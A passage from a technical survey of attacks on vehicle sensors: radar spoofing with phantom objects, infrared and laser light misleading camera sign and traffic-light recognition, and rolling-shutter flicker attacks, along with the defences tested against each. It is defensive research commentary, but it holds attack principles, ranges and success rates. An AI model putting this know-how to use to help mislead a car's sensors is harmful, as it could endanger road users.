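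Hunt and colleagues also staged several traffic scenes. In the stationary tests, a real car drove away from the radar at about 9 metres per second. The radar stopped detecting the car during one attack, and during another it showed a vehicle approaching instead of moving away. For the moving test, they put the two devices in separate cars travelling at about 13 and 4.5 metres per second (47 and 16 km/h). The radar in the slower car lost the faster car and showed a phantom coming towards it. The real car reappeared in the data when the attack ended.

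This is the only one of these studies in which false signals passed between two moving vehicles. But the radar was the 1.5 GHz stand-in, and the researchers processed its recordings afterwards, so no driving system could respond to the phantom. Kingery writes that the demonstrations used "real-world radar systems in actual cars moving at roadway speeds", which overstates the experiment. Both cars were real, but neither car's own radar was the target, and several of the demonstrations used a stationary radar.

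MadRadar weakens the argument that unknown radar settings protect a vehicle, but the attack is still expensive. Hunt and colleagues estimate that the parts needed to reach 77 to 81 GHz cost tens of thousands of dollars, and recording the whole 4 GHz band would need more expensive equipment. These costs tend to fall, so they are a poor long-term defence.

### Placing a phantom in the right lane

A phantom with a false distance and speed is most dangerous when it appears in the car's own lane. Its direction is harder to falsify because the radar calculates direction from tiny differences in arrival time between its antennas, so a signal from a single transmitter normally appears to come from that transmitter. mmSpoof could not change the direction, and Hunt and colleagues assumed that the false signal came from the angle at which the phantom was supposed to appear.

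In *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiao, Zhou and Yan used a method they call GhostRadar to create false objects at chosen distances and angles in a simulator that calculates how radar signals travel and reflect. The average errors were 0.45 m in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle.

The average angular error of 2.67 degrees causes a sideways error that grows with distance. At 20 m the sideways error is 0.9 m, so a phantom would usually still be in the intended lane. At 75 m it is 3.5 m, almost the width of an American motorway lane, so a phantom meant for the car's own lane could easily appear in the next one. Some errors would be larger than average.

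GhostRadar's description of earlier work as unable to produce false objects at different angles is too sweeping. Working over the air, Ordean and Garcia had placed phantom objects in several directions, and Sun and colleagues had shifted a real obstacle sideways. GhostRadar reports a measured average error for direction, but its test sent no radio signal and used no physical radar.

### What the experiments have and have not combined

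The studies differ most in what stood in for the car's radar and how the false signal reached it:

| Study | Radar under test | Path of the false signal | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Commercial, 60 GHz | Open air | Car with the radar at about 16 km/h; transmitters stationary |
| Komissarov and Wool | Software-defined radio, 1 GHz | Cable | None |
| Ordean and Garcia | Automotive-grade, 77 GHz | Open air, about 4 m | None |
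| Vennam and colleagues | Commercial, 24 GHz | Open air, up to 100 m | Car with the radar in one test; device stationary |
| Hunt and colleagues | Software-defined radio, 1.5 GHz | Open air | Two cars in one test |
| Xiao, Zhou and Yan | Simulated | Simulated | None reported |

Each important condition appears in the table, but no row contains all of them. To answer the practical question, a test needs a production car's own 76 to 81 GHz radar, normal traffic speeds, and a driving function that responds to the radar while the false signal is present. It must also report how many attempts failed, which most of these papers do not.

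Despite the gap, a physical barrier is unlikely because the same measurement principle applies at every frequency in the table. It is still uncertain how reliably an attacker could keep a false echo accurate on a moving car, and how often the car's other checks would reject it. The results give manufacturers good reason to treat false echoes as a design problem, but they can't be used to estimate how many cars on the road an attacker could affect.

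### Tests of 2026 and four-dimensional radar

Work published in 2026 has added little physical evidence. In *Mitigating Cybersecurity Attacks on Automotive Radar Systems*, Kahlert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to evaluate their own countermeasure, which uses randomised transmissions. They say that research on radar interference has overlooked deliberate, targeted signals. This is a fair description of much of that research, which assumes that other radars disturb a car only by accident, but it undervalues the experiments above.

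*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested software that combines radar with cameras. The researchers altered the radar data digitally by introducing wrong distances, adding false points or removing real ones. Such tests can show how software handles bad radar data, but not whether a radio signal could produce those errors.

Four-dimensional (4D) radar is the most important change in the sensors themselves. Conventional car radar measures distance, horizontal direction and speed, and 4D radar also measures height. It can therefore distinguish a bridge above the road from a stopped lorry. It also usually returns more points for each object, which gives software a rough outline of the object.

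High-resolution imaging radar could make a phantom harder to create. A false echo that appears as a single strong point would not look like a car, which reflects from its bumper, wheels and bodywork at slightly different distances and heights. Vennam and colleagues accept that such a radar, with good perception software, could expose their false objects, but they expect the false signals would still reduce its performance.

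4D radar data is still noisy despite the additional detail. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists strong clutter from roads, guard rails and nearby vehicles among the main difficulties of 4D radar, along with ghost reflections and receiver noise. Perception software has to tolerate such imperfections to detect real cars, so it might also accept an imperfect phantom. No published experiment appears to have sent false echoes to a 4D radar over the air, so it is not yet known whether the additional detail or this tolerance has the stronger effect.

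## Protecting radar against false echoes

Vehicle radars can interfere with one another even without an attacker, because most of them share the band between 76 and 81 GHz and nobody coordinates their signals. Some remedies for this accidental interference also make spoofing harder. Unlike another car's radar, however, a spoofer may adapt to the radar it disturbs.

### Interference between ordinary cars

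If a neighbouring radar's chirps rise at the same rate as the radar's own, they can produce the steady tone of a real object. If the radar's own chirp instead rises by 10 MHz every microsecond and the neighbour's by 30 MHz, their frequency difference changes by 20 MHz every microsecond. The resulting signal's energy spreads across many frequencies as noise, which hides weak echoes.

In *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026) consider interference manageable today because relatively few cars have radar, but they expect that to change. The United States, the European Union and Japan have adopted rules that make automatic emergency braking standard, and a car with advanced functions may carry seven radars instead of one.

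The General Motors team simulated a six-lane motorway on which every radar had randomly chosen settings. In light traffic, the radar under test detected its targets more than 95% of the time. In denser traffic, with most cars carrying radar, detection fell below 20% in the worst cases. Medium traffic was worse than heavy traffic because cars in heavy traffic blocked each other's signals. In the medium scenario, 33 of 143 vehicles had a clear line of sight to the radar, compared with 23 of 334 in the heavy one.

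The researchers also switched on real radars around a test radar. Fifteen of them raised its noise by 6.5 decibels, to about 4.5 times its previous level, which was within 1.5 decibels of the simulation's prediction. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, this cuts the maximum range by 31%. In an outdoor test of another radar, 30 interfering radars cut the range from 200 m to 80 m. A car travelling at 130 km/h can stop within 200 m by braking at 3.3 m/s², but to stop within 80 m it needs 8.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

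Under interference, a radar with a fixed detection threshold reported many objects that were not there. Another radar, which raised its threshold along with the noise as in the earlier guard rail example, reported no false objects but missed some real ones.

*Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which all radars use the same settings and can therefore create phantom objects. Bazzi and colleagues think this case is likely because manufacturers use only a limited number of configurations. In their simulated motorway traffic, with 150 vehicles per kilometre, a front radar could receive signals from more than 20 others. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) uses similar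 traffic to test radars that react to interference. Both teams modelled radars at 140 GHz, a band under discussion for future cars, so their exact figures do not apply to today's radars.

The three studies tested these remedies:

| Remedy | Study | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A separate band for each radar position on the car | Longman and colleagues | Helps, but less so in dense traffic with seven radars per car |
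| Radio waves that vibrate in different planes (polarisation) | Longman and colleagues | Helps moderately; reflections turn the plane |
| Random delays between chirps | Longman and colleagues | Almost no gain, since the radars' settings already differed |
| A shared timetable of times and frequencies | Longman and colleagues | Best of their four; needs synchronised clocks and cooperation |
| A new random frequency for every chirp | Bazzi and colleagues | Very effective, but only with a wide band |
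| A frequency chosen by compass direction | Bazzi and colleagues | Usually counterproductive, because each direction gets only part of the band |
| A new frequency when the radar detects interference | Miccoli and colleagues | Better than a fixed frequency; the best method depends on the available band |

How well changing frequency protects a radar depends heavily on the width of the band. With less than 1.5 GHz available and more than 20 possible interferers, Bazzi and colleagues found a probability well above 50% that a radar would lose three frames in a row, even if it changed frequency at random. A frame is one group of chirps, from which the radar calculates one set of objects. They counted a frame as lost when interference corrupted 5% of its chirps, a threshold they call pessimistic. With 3 GHz available and a threshold of 10%, changing frequency at every chirp almost eliminated failures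 of the front radar.

Software can also remove interference after the radar has received it. Oswald, Kulmer and Pernkopf's *On the Fractional Fourier Transform for FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation* (2026) describes a calculation that compresses an interfering chirp into a narrow peak, which the software can then cut out. They tested it on synthetic data and in a case study with real measurements. The method suits interference that looks different from an echo, so it would not remove a false echo that closely resembles a real one.

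### Changing the chirps unpredictably

A genuine echo is a copy of the signal the radar has just sent. If the radar varies its chirps at random, real objects therefore still produce a steady tone, but a signal that an attacker prepared in advance no longer matches the chirps.

*BlueFMCW* (2020) applies this idea within each chirp. The radar cuts the chirp into pieces and sends them in random order. For example, it could cut the 150 MHz chirp from the earlier example into four pieces and send them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The echo of a car 75 m ahead arrives half a microsecond late in every piece, so the tone is always 5 MHz. If a neighbouring radar sends its pieces in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, its frequency is off by a different amount in each piece, so its energy spreads across several frequencies.

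Each piece covers only a quarter of the bandwidth, so a single piece would give a distance resolution four times worse. To restore the full resolution, the software puts the recorded pieces back in their original order before calculating the distance. This works only if the pieces cover the whole band without gaps or overlaps.

The simulations used 24 GHz, 32 pieces per chirp and up to ten interfering radars. In the median case, a real object's peak was about 80 times as strong as the strongest false one (19 decibels), compared with about 1.6 times (2 decibels) for an ordinary radar. A strong false signal could still hide a distant car, because its energy raises the noise. The test did not include a physical radar, and making a radar jump in frequency 32 times per chirp would be demanding. Miccoli and colleagues describe even one arbitrary jump per chirp as hard to implement.

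*Frequency-shifted FMCW method against DRFM spoofing attacks* divides the chirp into parts and shifts the frequency of each, to counter devices that record a radar's signal and repeat it. Toker and Alsweiss (2020) kept a standard 77 GHz radar front end and changed only the signal processing in its firmware, which should be cheaper to adopt than new hardware. They based their attack scenarios on signals from real radars of the same family, which makes their test more realistic than a pure simulation.

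How often the radar changes its chirps also matters. MadRadar needed less than a quarter of a second to learn a radar's settings, so changing them once a second would give little protection. Qian and Pathak (2025), in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, note that randomised chirps do not stop every kind of spoofing device, so a radar may need a second type of check.

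### Chirps that expose a false target

*A Frequency-Domain Spoofing Attack on FMCW Radars and Its Mitigation Technique* introduced the hybrid-chirp waveform, which uses chirps that rise at different rates. A real object appears at the same distance with each chirp. For the car 75 m ahead, a chirp that rises by 10 MHz per microsecond gives a tone of 5 MHz, and one that rises by 20 MHz per microsecond gives 10 MHz. Both tones correspond to 75 m. If a signal produced a 5 MHz tone with both chirps, the radar would calculate 75 m from the first and 37.5 m from the second. No object can be at both distances, so the software can reject the signal.

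Using two types of chirp makes the speed measurement worse. If the two types alternate, the interval between chirps of the same type doubles, and the highest speed the radar can measure without ambiguity halves. In the earlier example it would fall from 49 to about 24 metres per second (88 km/h), and oncoming cars on a country road often approach faster than that. The radar could instead send all chirps of one type and then all of the other, which keeps the speed range. But each group then lasts half as long, so the radar is less able to separate similar speeds. Qian and Pathak measured both effects on a 77 GHz radar.

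Their own method, SCR, avoids these losses by leaving the chirps' shape unchanged. It uses two checks to look for frequency shifts that a device has imposed on the signal.

The speed check relies on a real object's Doppler shift growing with the radar's frequency. SCR splits a 4 GHz chirp into a lower half centred on 78 GHz and an upper half centred on 80 GHz. An object approaching at 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by 520 Hz in the lower half and 533 Hz in the upper half, while a shift imposed by an attacker is the same in both.

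To check distances, the radar sends every second chirp after a slightly irregular pause. Real objects appear in the data from both the regular and the irregular chirps. A false distance created by an imposed frequency shift appears only in the data from the regular chirps, because the irregular pauses scatter its phase.

Qian and Pathak tested SCR with a commercial 77 GHz radar, indoors on carts and outdoors on a car bonnet. Both checks reliably separated false objects from real ones at up to 15 m. Beyond that, the test device's signal was too weak for the radar to detect. In the driving test, at no more than 24 km/h, the radar detected the device from about 10 m. This is stronger evidence than the simulations of *BlueFMCW*, but the distances and speeds were far below those on a motorway.

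With SCR, the radar kept its normal range and resolution but needed more computing time. SCR took 605 milliseconds per frame, compared with 6.5 for standard processing, so it could check 1.6 frames a second, while the radars in the General Motors simulation sent 25 to 30. The speed check took 546 milliseconds and the distance check only 57, so a manufacturer could start with the distance check. The software ran in MATLAB, a research tool, and would probably run faster on dedicated chips.

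The speed check also needs a wide chirp. The long-range radars in the General Motors simulation sweep only about 150 MHz, which would make the difference between the two halves much harder to measure. Harmless devices could also trigger an alarm. Some researchers want road signs to send information by modifying radar signals, and SCR cannot distinguish such a sign from an attacker without further processing.

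### Checking an object's movement over time

Software can check whether the radar's distance and speed readings agree, with no change to the radar itself. Suppose a car is 50 m ahead, the measured closing speed is 5 m/s, and the distance readings scatter by about half a metre. At 25 frames a second, the gap should shrink by 0.2 m between frames, which is too small a change to distinguish from the scatter. After a second, it should have shrunk by 5 m. If the distance reading is still about 50 m, one of the measurements is wrong.

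The software can also check detected objects against physical limits. A car cannot brake much harder than 10 m/s² on an ordinary road, and it cannot jump sideways by a whole lane between two frames. Sudden appearance is a poor criterion, because a stopped car appears suddenly when the vehicle blocking it from view changes lanes.

The main drawback of checking radar echoes before acting on them is delay. If the check takes one second, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped car 60 m ahead has to brake at 5 m/s² instead of 3.3 m/s². Braking gently during the check would recover some of the lost stopping distance.

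The check catches false echoes that change only the distance, but probably not a consistent phantom such as the one Komissarov and Wool sent through a cable. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one, since software that bridges gaps in the detections of a real car does the same for a false one. There appear to be no published figures on how many false echoes this check catches on a production radar, or how many real cars it rejects.

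### Comparing radar with other sensors

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang et al., 2025) lists better waveforms and verification with a different type of sensor among the main defences for radio sensing. In a car, the second sensor is usually a camera. If the radar reports a car 40 m ahead, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels should show an object about 45 pixels wide, assuming the car is 1.8 m wide. If the camera shows an empty lane instead, that is good evidence that the radar echo is false.

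The camera is less useful for checking the distance the radar measures. A car that fills 45 pixels could be 1.6 m wide and 36 m away, or 2 m wide and 44 m away. Comparing the two sensors can therefore reveal a nonexistent object more easily than an error of a few metres in the distance to a real one.

The software also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose the radar detects 95% of stopped cars and the camera 90%, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, it misses 14.5% of stopped cars. If it brakes when either does, it misses 0.5% but also brakes for a false obstacle reported by either sensor. Requiring agreement is least sensible at night or in fog, when the camera may detect nothing and the radar is most valuable. A compromise is to brake gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and hard only when the other confirms it, though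 this again lengthens the stopping distance somewhat.

### What cars already use

Carmakers already use adaptive thresholds and tracking, and combine radar with cameras, mainly to cope with clutter and ordinary faults. These measures offer some protection against spoofing, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

The new waveforms are still mostly confined to research papers. According to Miccoli and colleagues, a radar that picks one starting frequency and keeps using it is "likely representative" of those on the market. SCR and the firmware of Toker and Alsweiss are closest to practical use because both work with existing 77 GHz hardware. Manufacturers may adopt some of these ideas to deal with accidental interference before they do so to prevent spoofing, since all of them will face interference as more cars carry radar. A radar that changes frequency to avoid interference from other radars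 would also be harder to imitate, especially if it changed with every chirp.

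## Invisible infrared light and vehicle cameras

A camera records the light that comes through its lens and, unlike a radar, sends out no signal of its own. Some vehicle cameras also record near infrared light, which the driver cannot see.

### Why cameras register infrared

An image sensor is a silicon chip with millions of tiny light detectors. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and the chip measures how many each detector collects. Near infrared light frees electrons just as visible light does, but the human eye hardly responds to it. The limit of human vision differs slightly between people. Wang, Yao and colleagues surveyed 200 people for *I Can See the Light* (2021) and found seven who could see some near infrared light.

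The detectors cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers usually put a red, green or blue filter over each one. These filters separate visible colours well but let much of the near infrared through. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) notes that the three filters respond similarly to near infrared, so a camera using only infrared light takes a black-and-white picture.

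When infrared mixes with visible light, the picture takes on a false colour. Sensors usually pick up less red and blue than green, so the camera's software amplifies the red and blue readings to make grey objects look grey. Suppose a grey road gives readings of 50 for red, 100 for green and 50 for blue. The software doubles red and blue, so all three become 100. If infrared in the sunlight adds 20 to each reading, the corrected values are 140, 120 and 140. Red and blue now exceed green, so the road looks slightly magenta.

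Software can largely correct a tint that covers the whole picture, but not one that covers only part of it. The false colour depends on the camera. It can be purple or orange as well as magenta, according to *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024).

An infrared-cut filter prevents the problem by blocking near infrared and letting visible light through. It is usually a thin piece of coated glass between the lens and the sensor. Most ordinary cameras have one because people want accurate colours. Surveillance cameras often use the filter by day and move it out of the way at night.

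### Why some vehicle cameras have no filter

Vehicle cameras have to work in the dark, and moonlight and many lamps contain near infrared. If a street at night gives the sensor as much near infrared as visible light, a camera without an infrared filter collects the same amount of light in half the time, for example in 10 milliseconds instead of 20. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then moves 20 cm during the exposure instead of 40 cm, so the picture is less blurred.

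Some vehicle cameras have clear filters in place of some of the colour filters. Wang and colleagues write that the front and side cameras of the Tesla Model 3 have red, blue and clear filters but no green. These cameras record colours less accurately, but their pictures are meant for software, not people.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) add in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that an infrared-cut filter makes lane markings harder to detect. Cost is a weaker reason to leave the filter out. Wang and colleagues estimated that it adds 10% to 15% to the price of a camera, but they used catalogue prices, and a carmaker ordering millions would probably pay far less. Even cheap webcams usually have an infrared-cut filter.

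### Four effects on two cars

Wang and colleagues were the first to study in depth how infrared light affects the cameras of automated vehicles. They used infrared LEDs, mostly at night, and tested a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ equipped for automated driving. They demonstrated four effects but did not report success rates.

**False traffic lights.** The researchers put infrared LEDs into a model traffic light, which looked unlit to people. The Tesla's display showed a red light and, in one test, also a stop line. The model was much smaller than a real signal, so the car's software evidently did not check the size. The software did take some account of position, because it classed the model as an obstacle when the model was too low.

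The Tesla detected the false light only within about 10 m. At 50 km/h a car covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, and even emergency braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop the car. Such a light could therefore make a car brake suddenly, but the car would be unlikely to stop before the line unless it was already moving slowly.

**False objects from infrared light.** With one real vehicle ahead, infrared lights made the Tesla display two vehicles and a pedestrian. The software normally checks the car's three forward cameras against one another, and the false objects appeared only when it had to rely on one of them. The car gave no warning that it had lost the other two. Manufacturers could address this by warning the driver, or limiting what the car does by itself, whenever a forward camera is unavailable. The experiment did not test whether radar or another sensor would have contradicted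 the false objects.

**Unexplained warnings.** Infrared light blinded the car's outside cameras, and the dashboard reported that they were blocked or blinded. The paper describes this effect as ruining the "in-car user experience", though it did not involve cameras inside the car. A driver who sees nothing in front of the lens may mistake the warning for a software fault, but the car was right to report that a sensor had failed.

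**Errors in mapping and localisation.** In an indoor car park, where there is no GPS signal, a car can work out its position from camera images using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Software picks out distinctive points in each image, finds the same points in the next one and calculates from their shift how the camera has moved.

If a pillar stands 20 m ahead of a camera and 2 m to the right, and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the pillar appears 100 pixels to the right of the centre of the picture. After the car has driven 1 m, the pillar is 19 m ahead and appears 105 pixels to the right. From the pillar's known position, the software can calculate that the car has moved 1 m. If the software matches the image to a different pillar, it calculates a movement that did not happen.

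The researchers placed dozens of blinking infrared LEDs in a car park and drove the Lincoln through it at 6 to 8 km/h. The LEDs were bright and looked identical, so the software picked them as distinctive points and confused them with one another. The calculated path followed the real one closely without the LEDs, but with them it broke into disconnected pieces and at one point showed the car driving into the sky. The car needed six interventions in about 430 m.

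The error was so large that a simple check would catch it, since a car cannot leave the ground. The software was an open-source SLAM program, whereas a commercial parking system might compare the result with wheel sensors or laser scans. Outdoors, GPS could correct the position. The experiment is good evidence that camera-based SLAM is vulnerable to infrared light, but weak evidence of how a finished product would respond.

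### Infrared light reflected from traffic signs

Shining light into a moving camera is difficult, so later studies illuminated objects in the camera's view. Sato and colleagues directed an infrared laser at traffic signs. People see an ordinary sign, but a camera without an infrared filter also records the reflected spot, which may cause the recognition software to misread or miss the sign. The laser can stay aimed at the sign, so it doesn't have to follow the car.

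The researchers tested real stop signs and American speed limit signs with two automotive cameras, a general-purpose camera and a webcam. They had to remove an infrared-cut filter from one of the automotive cameras. They tested two designs of sign recognition software. One uses a single neural network to find and identify signs in one step. The other uses one network to find the sign and another to identify it, which works better when there are hundreds of types of sign.

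In indoor tests with a stationary camera and sign, the software misread or missed the sign in 100% of trials for almost every combination. The paper reports 100% on all four cameras, but its figures include one combination at 90%.

As a control, the researchers placed the infrared spot at random. This never affected three of the four stop sign models and misled the fourth in 20% of trials, but it misled one of the speed limit models in every trial. That model detected signs poorly even without interference, so its failures are weak evidence about how a well-trained system would behave.

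The researchers mounted a camera in a car and drove toward the signs from 12 m away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. With one of the automotive cameras, the software misread the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames, by day and by night. It misread the stop sign in 80.5% to 100% of frames, with lower rates in daylight and at higher speeds. These percentages are based on individual video frames, and driving software that combines many frames may handle a mix of correct and incorrect readings differently.

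Whether the attack works on other software depends strongly on the sign. When the researchers tuned the light to one network and then tried it on others, the speed limit sign fooled the new network in all six combinations, but the stop sign did so in only one. The object detector YOLOv3 missed the stop sign at the distance for which they had tuned the light but recognised it at the three other distances. Attackers who do not know the car's software would therefore find stop signs considerably harder to attack.

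Two more recent studies used no lasers. Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared light onto signs to produce a specific misreading, such as a speed limit of 100 read as 30, which is harder than causing just any error. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, mounted an infrared display in front of signs and tested 12 recognition models. Neither study tested a production car's own camera.

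| Study | Movement | Frames misread |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Car at 5 to 13 km/h | 80.5% to 100% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Car at 10 and 30 km/h | 79.8% to 99.4% |
| Kühr and colleagues | Camera stationary, 5 to 20 m from the sign | 0% to 100% |

The wide range in the last row comes mainly from distance. With a small display, one network misread every frame of a speed limit sign at 10 m or more and none at 5 m. The correct reading at 5 m comes too late to help the driver much, because a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. When the researchers switched off the infrared light but left the display running, the networks recognised nearly all the signs correctly, so the infrared light caused the errors, not the display itself.

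### Traffic lights that seem to be on

Low sun can make an unlit traffic light look lit, because sunlight enters the lens and bounces off the reflector behind the bulb. In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) produced the same effect by shining visible and infrared laser light at a real signal with incandescent bulbs. Under infrared light, a signal that looks dark to a person can look lit to a camera without an infrared filter.

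The researchers tested the recognition models in the self-driving platforms Apollo and Autoware, and a third model they had trained on American traffic lights. In the basic infrared test, Apollo and the American model both read a red light as green in some cases, which is the most dangerous error because the car might enter a junction with crossing traffic. Autoware still read the red light correctly but misread a green light as red.

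In the only moving test, the camera approached the signal at 2.6 km/h, slower than walking pace, in a dimly lit room. The American model, the only one of the three tested this way, misread red as green in 86% of frames and green as red in 100%. The researchers left outdoor tests to future work. They also did not test LED signals, which lack the large reflector behind the bulb in older signals and are gradually replacing them.

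### Daylight, distance and aim

Sunlight contains a lot of near infrared, so a weak artificial source hardly stands out against it. Wang and colleagues worked mainly at night for this reason and described their daylight results as unpredictable. Kühr and colleagues' display cannot work in bright daylight because the camera's exposures become too short to capture the complete picture.

The attacks by Sato and colleagues and by Zimmer and colleagues worked outdoors by day, but in both studies the light on the signs was only about 1,000 lux. That is typical of an overcast day, while direct sunshine can reach 100,000 lux. Sato and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to work in strong sunshine without a much more powerful laser, which could injure people's eyes. The daytime results are therefore good evidence about overcast days and dusk, but not about sunny days.

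Sato and colleagues tuned the infrared light for one level of room lighting. The stop sign results held until the room lighting was a little more than twice that level, then dropped sharply, while the speed limit results did not change. This is probably because a coloured spot stands out more clearly on a white speed limit sign than on a red stop sign.

Distance limits every method. The false traffic light worked up to about 10 m from the Tesla. The laser reflections worked with the source up to 25 m from the sign, and their success rate fell to zero beyond that. Better optics could extend the laser's range.

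Aiming is the main obstacle to shining light directly into a camera. Wang and colleagues accept that vibration and speed make it harder to keep the light on a camera in a moving car, but they call the task relatively easy because light arrives without delay. This argument is weak because the difficulty is following the car, not the light's travel time. They also did not measure success at different speeds. Lighting a sign avoids the aiming problem but limits the attacker to one place. It also requires equipment at the roadside or on the sign that a passer-by or road worker could find.

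### Detecting the infrared or blocking it

The researchers proposed several ways for software to recognise infrared light. Wang and colleagues used the fact that a real red light also shines on the road. Road surfaces absorb most near infrared, so a light that looks red but casts no red glow on the road is suspicious. On their recordings the detector reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that, given one infrared light and one real light, it would rate the infrared one as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers considered this good enough to warn a driver. It is too low for a car that must decide by itself, because a drive through a city at night includes hundreds of real red lights that it could wrongly flag. The check also cannot protect signs, because they do not give off light.

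Sato and colleagues tested an existing defence, PatchCleanser, which was designed for pictures with altered areas. It covers parts of the picture in turn and accepts an answer if the covered versions agree. This works for a photo of a dog, which is still recognisable when partly hidden, but a 35 mph sign can look like an 85 mph sign when part of the 3 is covered. PatchCleanser reduced accuracy on normal signs from 95% to 82% and certified a wrong answer in 54% of simulated attacks.

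Their own detector looks for the typical false colours and the fine grain that laser light produces on a rough surface. It found 96% of the attacks in a daytime sample and 92% at night, and it wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.7% of the normal pictures. Each sample had only 75 normal pictures, so these rates amount to two and five false alarms. All the pictures came from one camera, and the false colours vary between cameras, so a manufacturer would need to recalibrate the detector for each model. Ordinary infrared lamps do not produce the same grain, so the detector would probably miss them.

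Zimmer and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 99% for a detector that divides the image of the sign into regions and looks for traces of infrared light. They designed it specifically for infrared light on signs, so the score does not show how well it would work against other kinds of interference.

An infrared-cut filter is more reliable than any of these detectors because it blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor, whatever the light's source or shape. Wang and colleagues call it the easiest defence and expect it to be more robust than their own software. Its main drawback is poorer vision at night, when a missed pedestrian is a more common danger than an infrared attack. Adding a filter to an existing design also changes the camera's colours, so engineers have to recalibrate the camera and probably retrain the perception software.

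If only some of a car's forward cameras had the infrared filter, the car could compare filtered and unfiltered pictures and still keep its night vision. A red light or an odd spot on a sign that appeared only in the unfiltered picture would be suspect. The cameras would need overlapping views, and the filtered ones would be least useful in the dark, when infrared attacks are most effective.

### What carmakers have disclosed

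Sato and colleagues note that manufacturers seldom disclose whether a camera has an infrared filter. The Tesla Model 3 is the only car they name whose cameras, to their knowledge, lack one. Zimmer and colleagues write that Mercedes and the supplier Mobileye deliberately use cameras that remain sensitive to near infrared. They did not test these companies' cars, so their claim is evidence that the cameras can detect infrared light, but not that the light would mislead the finished systems.

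Wang and colleagues tested only one production car and one research platform, which is too few to support their claim to have proved that carmakers had not considered infrared attacks. A company may also know of the weakness and still prefer better night vision. Some manufacturers have taken an interest since then. A researcher at Toyota InfoTech Labs co-authored both the laser study on signs and the one on traffic lights, and the lab helped fund them.

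Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and the sensor makers Sony and onsemi. None appears to have responded publicly, so it is not known whether any has changed a camera or its software.

Zimmer and colleagues note that some newer cameras also lack infrared filters, including a recent vehicle camera module from e-con Systems. They also describe new day-and-night sensors meant to give more accurate colours by day, much as a filter would, while staying sensitive to infrared at night. If these sensors can separate infrared from visible light in each picture, software could check a suspicious sign or signal for infrared directly. But a sensor that corrects colours only in daylight would leave the camera vulnerable at night, when infrared attacks work best.

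## Flickering and pulsed light and vehicle cameras

A camera with an infrared filter can still record flicker that the driver cannot see. The human eye blends fast flicker into a steady glow, while a camera may catch the light in one part of the picture and miss it in another. Because the flickering light is visible light, a filter cannot remove it without also spoiling the picture.

### How flicker becomes stripes

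Most phones and cars have cameras with a rolling shutter, which reads the image out row by row, so the rows record slightly different moments. The camera in Baidu's Apollo reference design has 1,088 rows and takes about a thirtieth of a second to read them all. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 65 cm in that time.

A phone can show the effect harmlessly. Some LED lamps, especially dimmed ones, switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. If a phone films a white wall under such a lamp, rows that collect light while the lamp is on come out bright and the others dark. If the lamp goes through four on-off cycles while the phone reads 1,000 rows, the wall appears to have four bright and four dark bands, each about 125 rows high. In a video the bands usually drift up or down, because each frame starts at a different point in the lamp's cycle.

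The exposure time, during which each row collects light, determines how clear the bands are. With an exposure of half a cycle, some rows catch a whole flash and others catch none. With an exposure of ten and a half cycles, every row catches between ten and eleven flashes, so the brightest rows are only 10% brighter than the darkest. Daylight also weakens the bands because it adds the same amount of light to every row.

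### Coloured bands over traffic lights

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used the rolling shutter to make software misread traffic lights. They shone a pulsed red or green laser into the camera, which put a coloured band across part of the picture. When the band covered a traffic light, the software sometimes read red as green or green as red.

They first tested five stationary cameras with two recognition systems, one of them Apollo's. On average, the software identified a red light as green in 20.5% of cases and a green light as red in 45.0%. The most vulnerable camera, which had the image sensor that Tesla is thought to use, had rates of 30% and 86.25%. On average, the software also failed to recognise the light in another 35% of the red-light cases and 27% of the green-light cases. That error is less dangerous, because a car can use a detailed map to determine that there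 should be a traffic light and slow down.

Hitting a moving camera was harder. With the laser mounted inside the car, which removed the aiming problem, the attack worked in 23 of 27 drives at 5 to 20 km/h. In a more realistic test, a researcher stood at the roadside 40 to 80 m away and aimed by hand. The laser reached the camera in 77 of 88 drives (87.5%, though the paper gives 89.8%). The software read red as green in 16 of 38 drives and green as red in 9 of 50.

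Yan and colleagues replayed their best results in a simulator to study the effect on driving. In some cases Apollo ran a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped suddenly in the middle of a junction. The simulation shows what an error lasting about a second could do, but not how often such an error would occur. The researchers accept that an attacker cannot predict exactly where the band will appear, so success depends partly on chance. The beam is also visible and can injure the eyes of people in the car.

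### LED stripes on traffic signs

As in the infrared studies, researchers have also shone light on signs instead of into the camera. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, 2021) used flickering LED light on objects to mislead image recognition, but the resulting stripes in the image could lose their effect when they drifted to another part of it.

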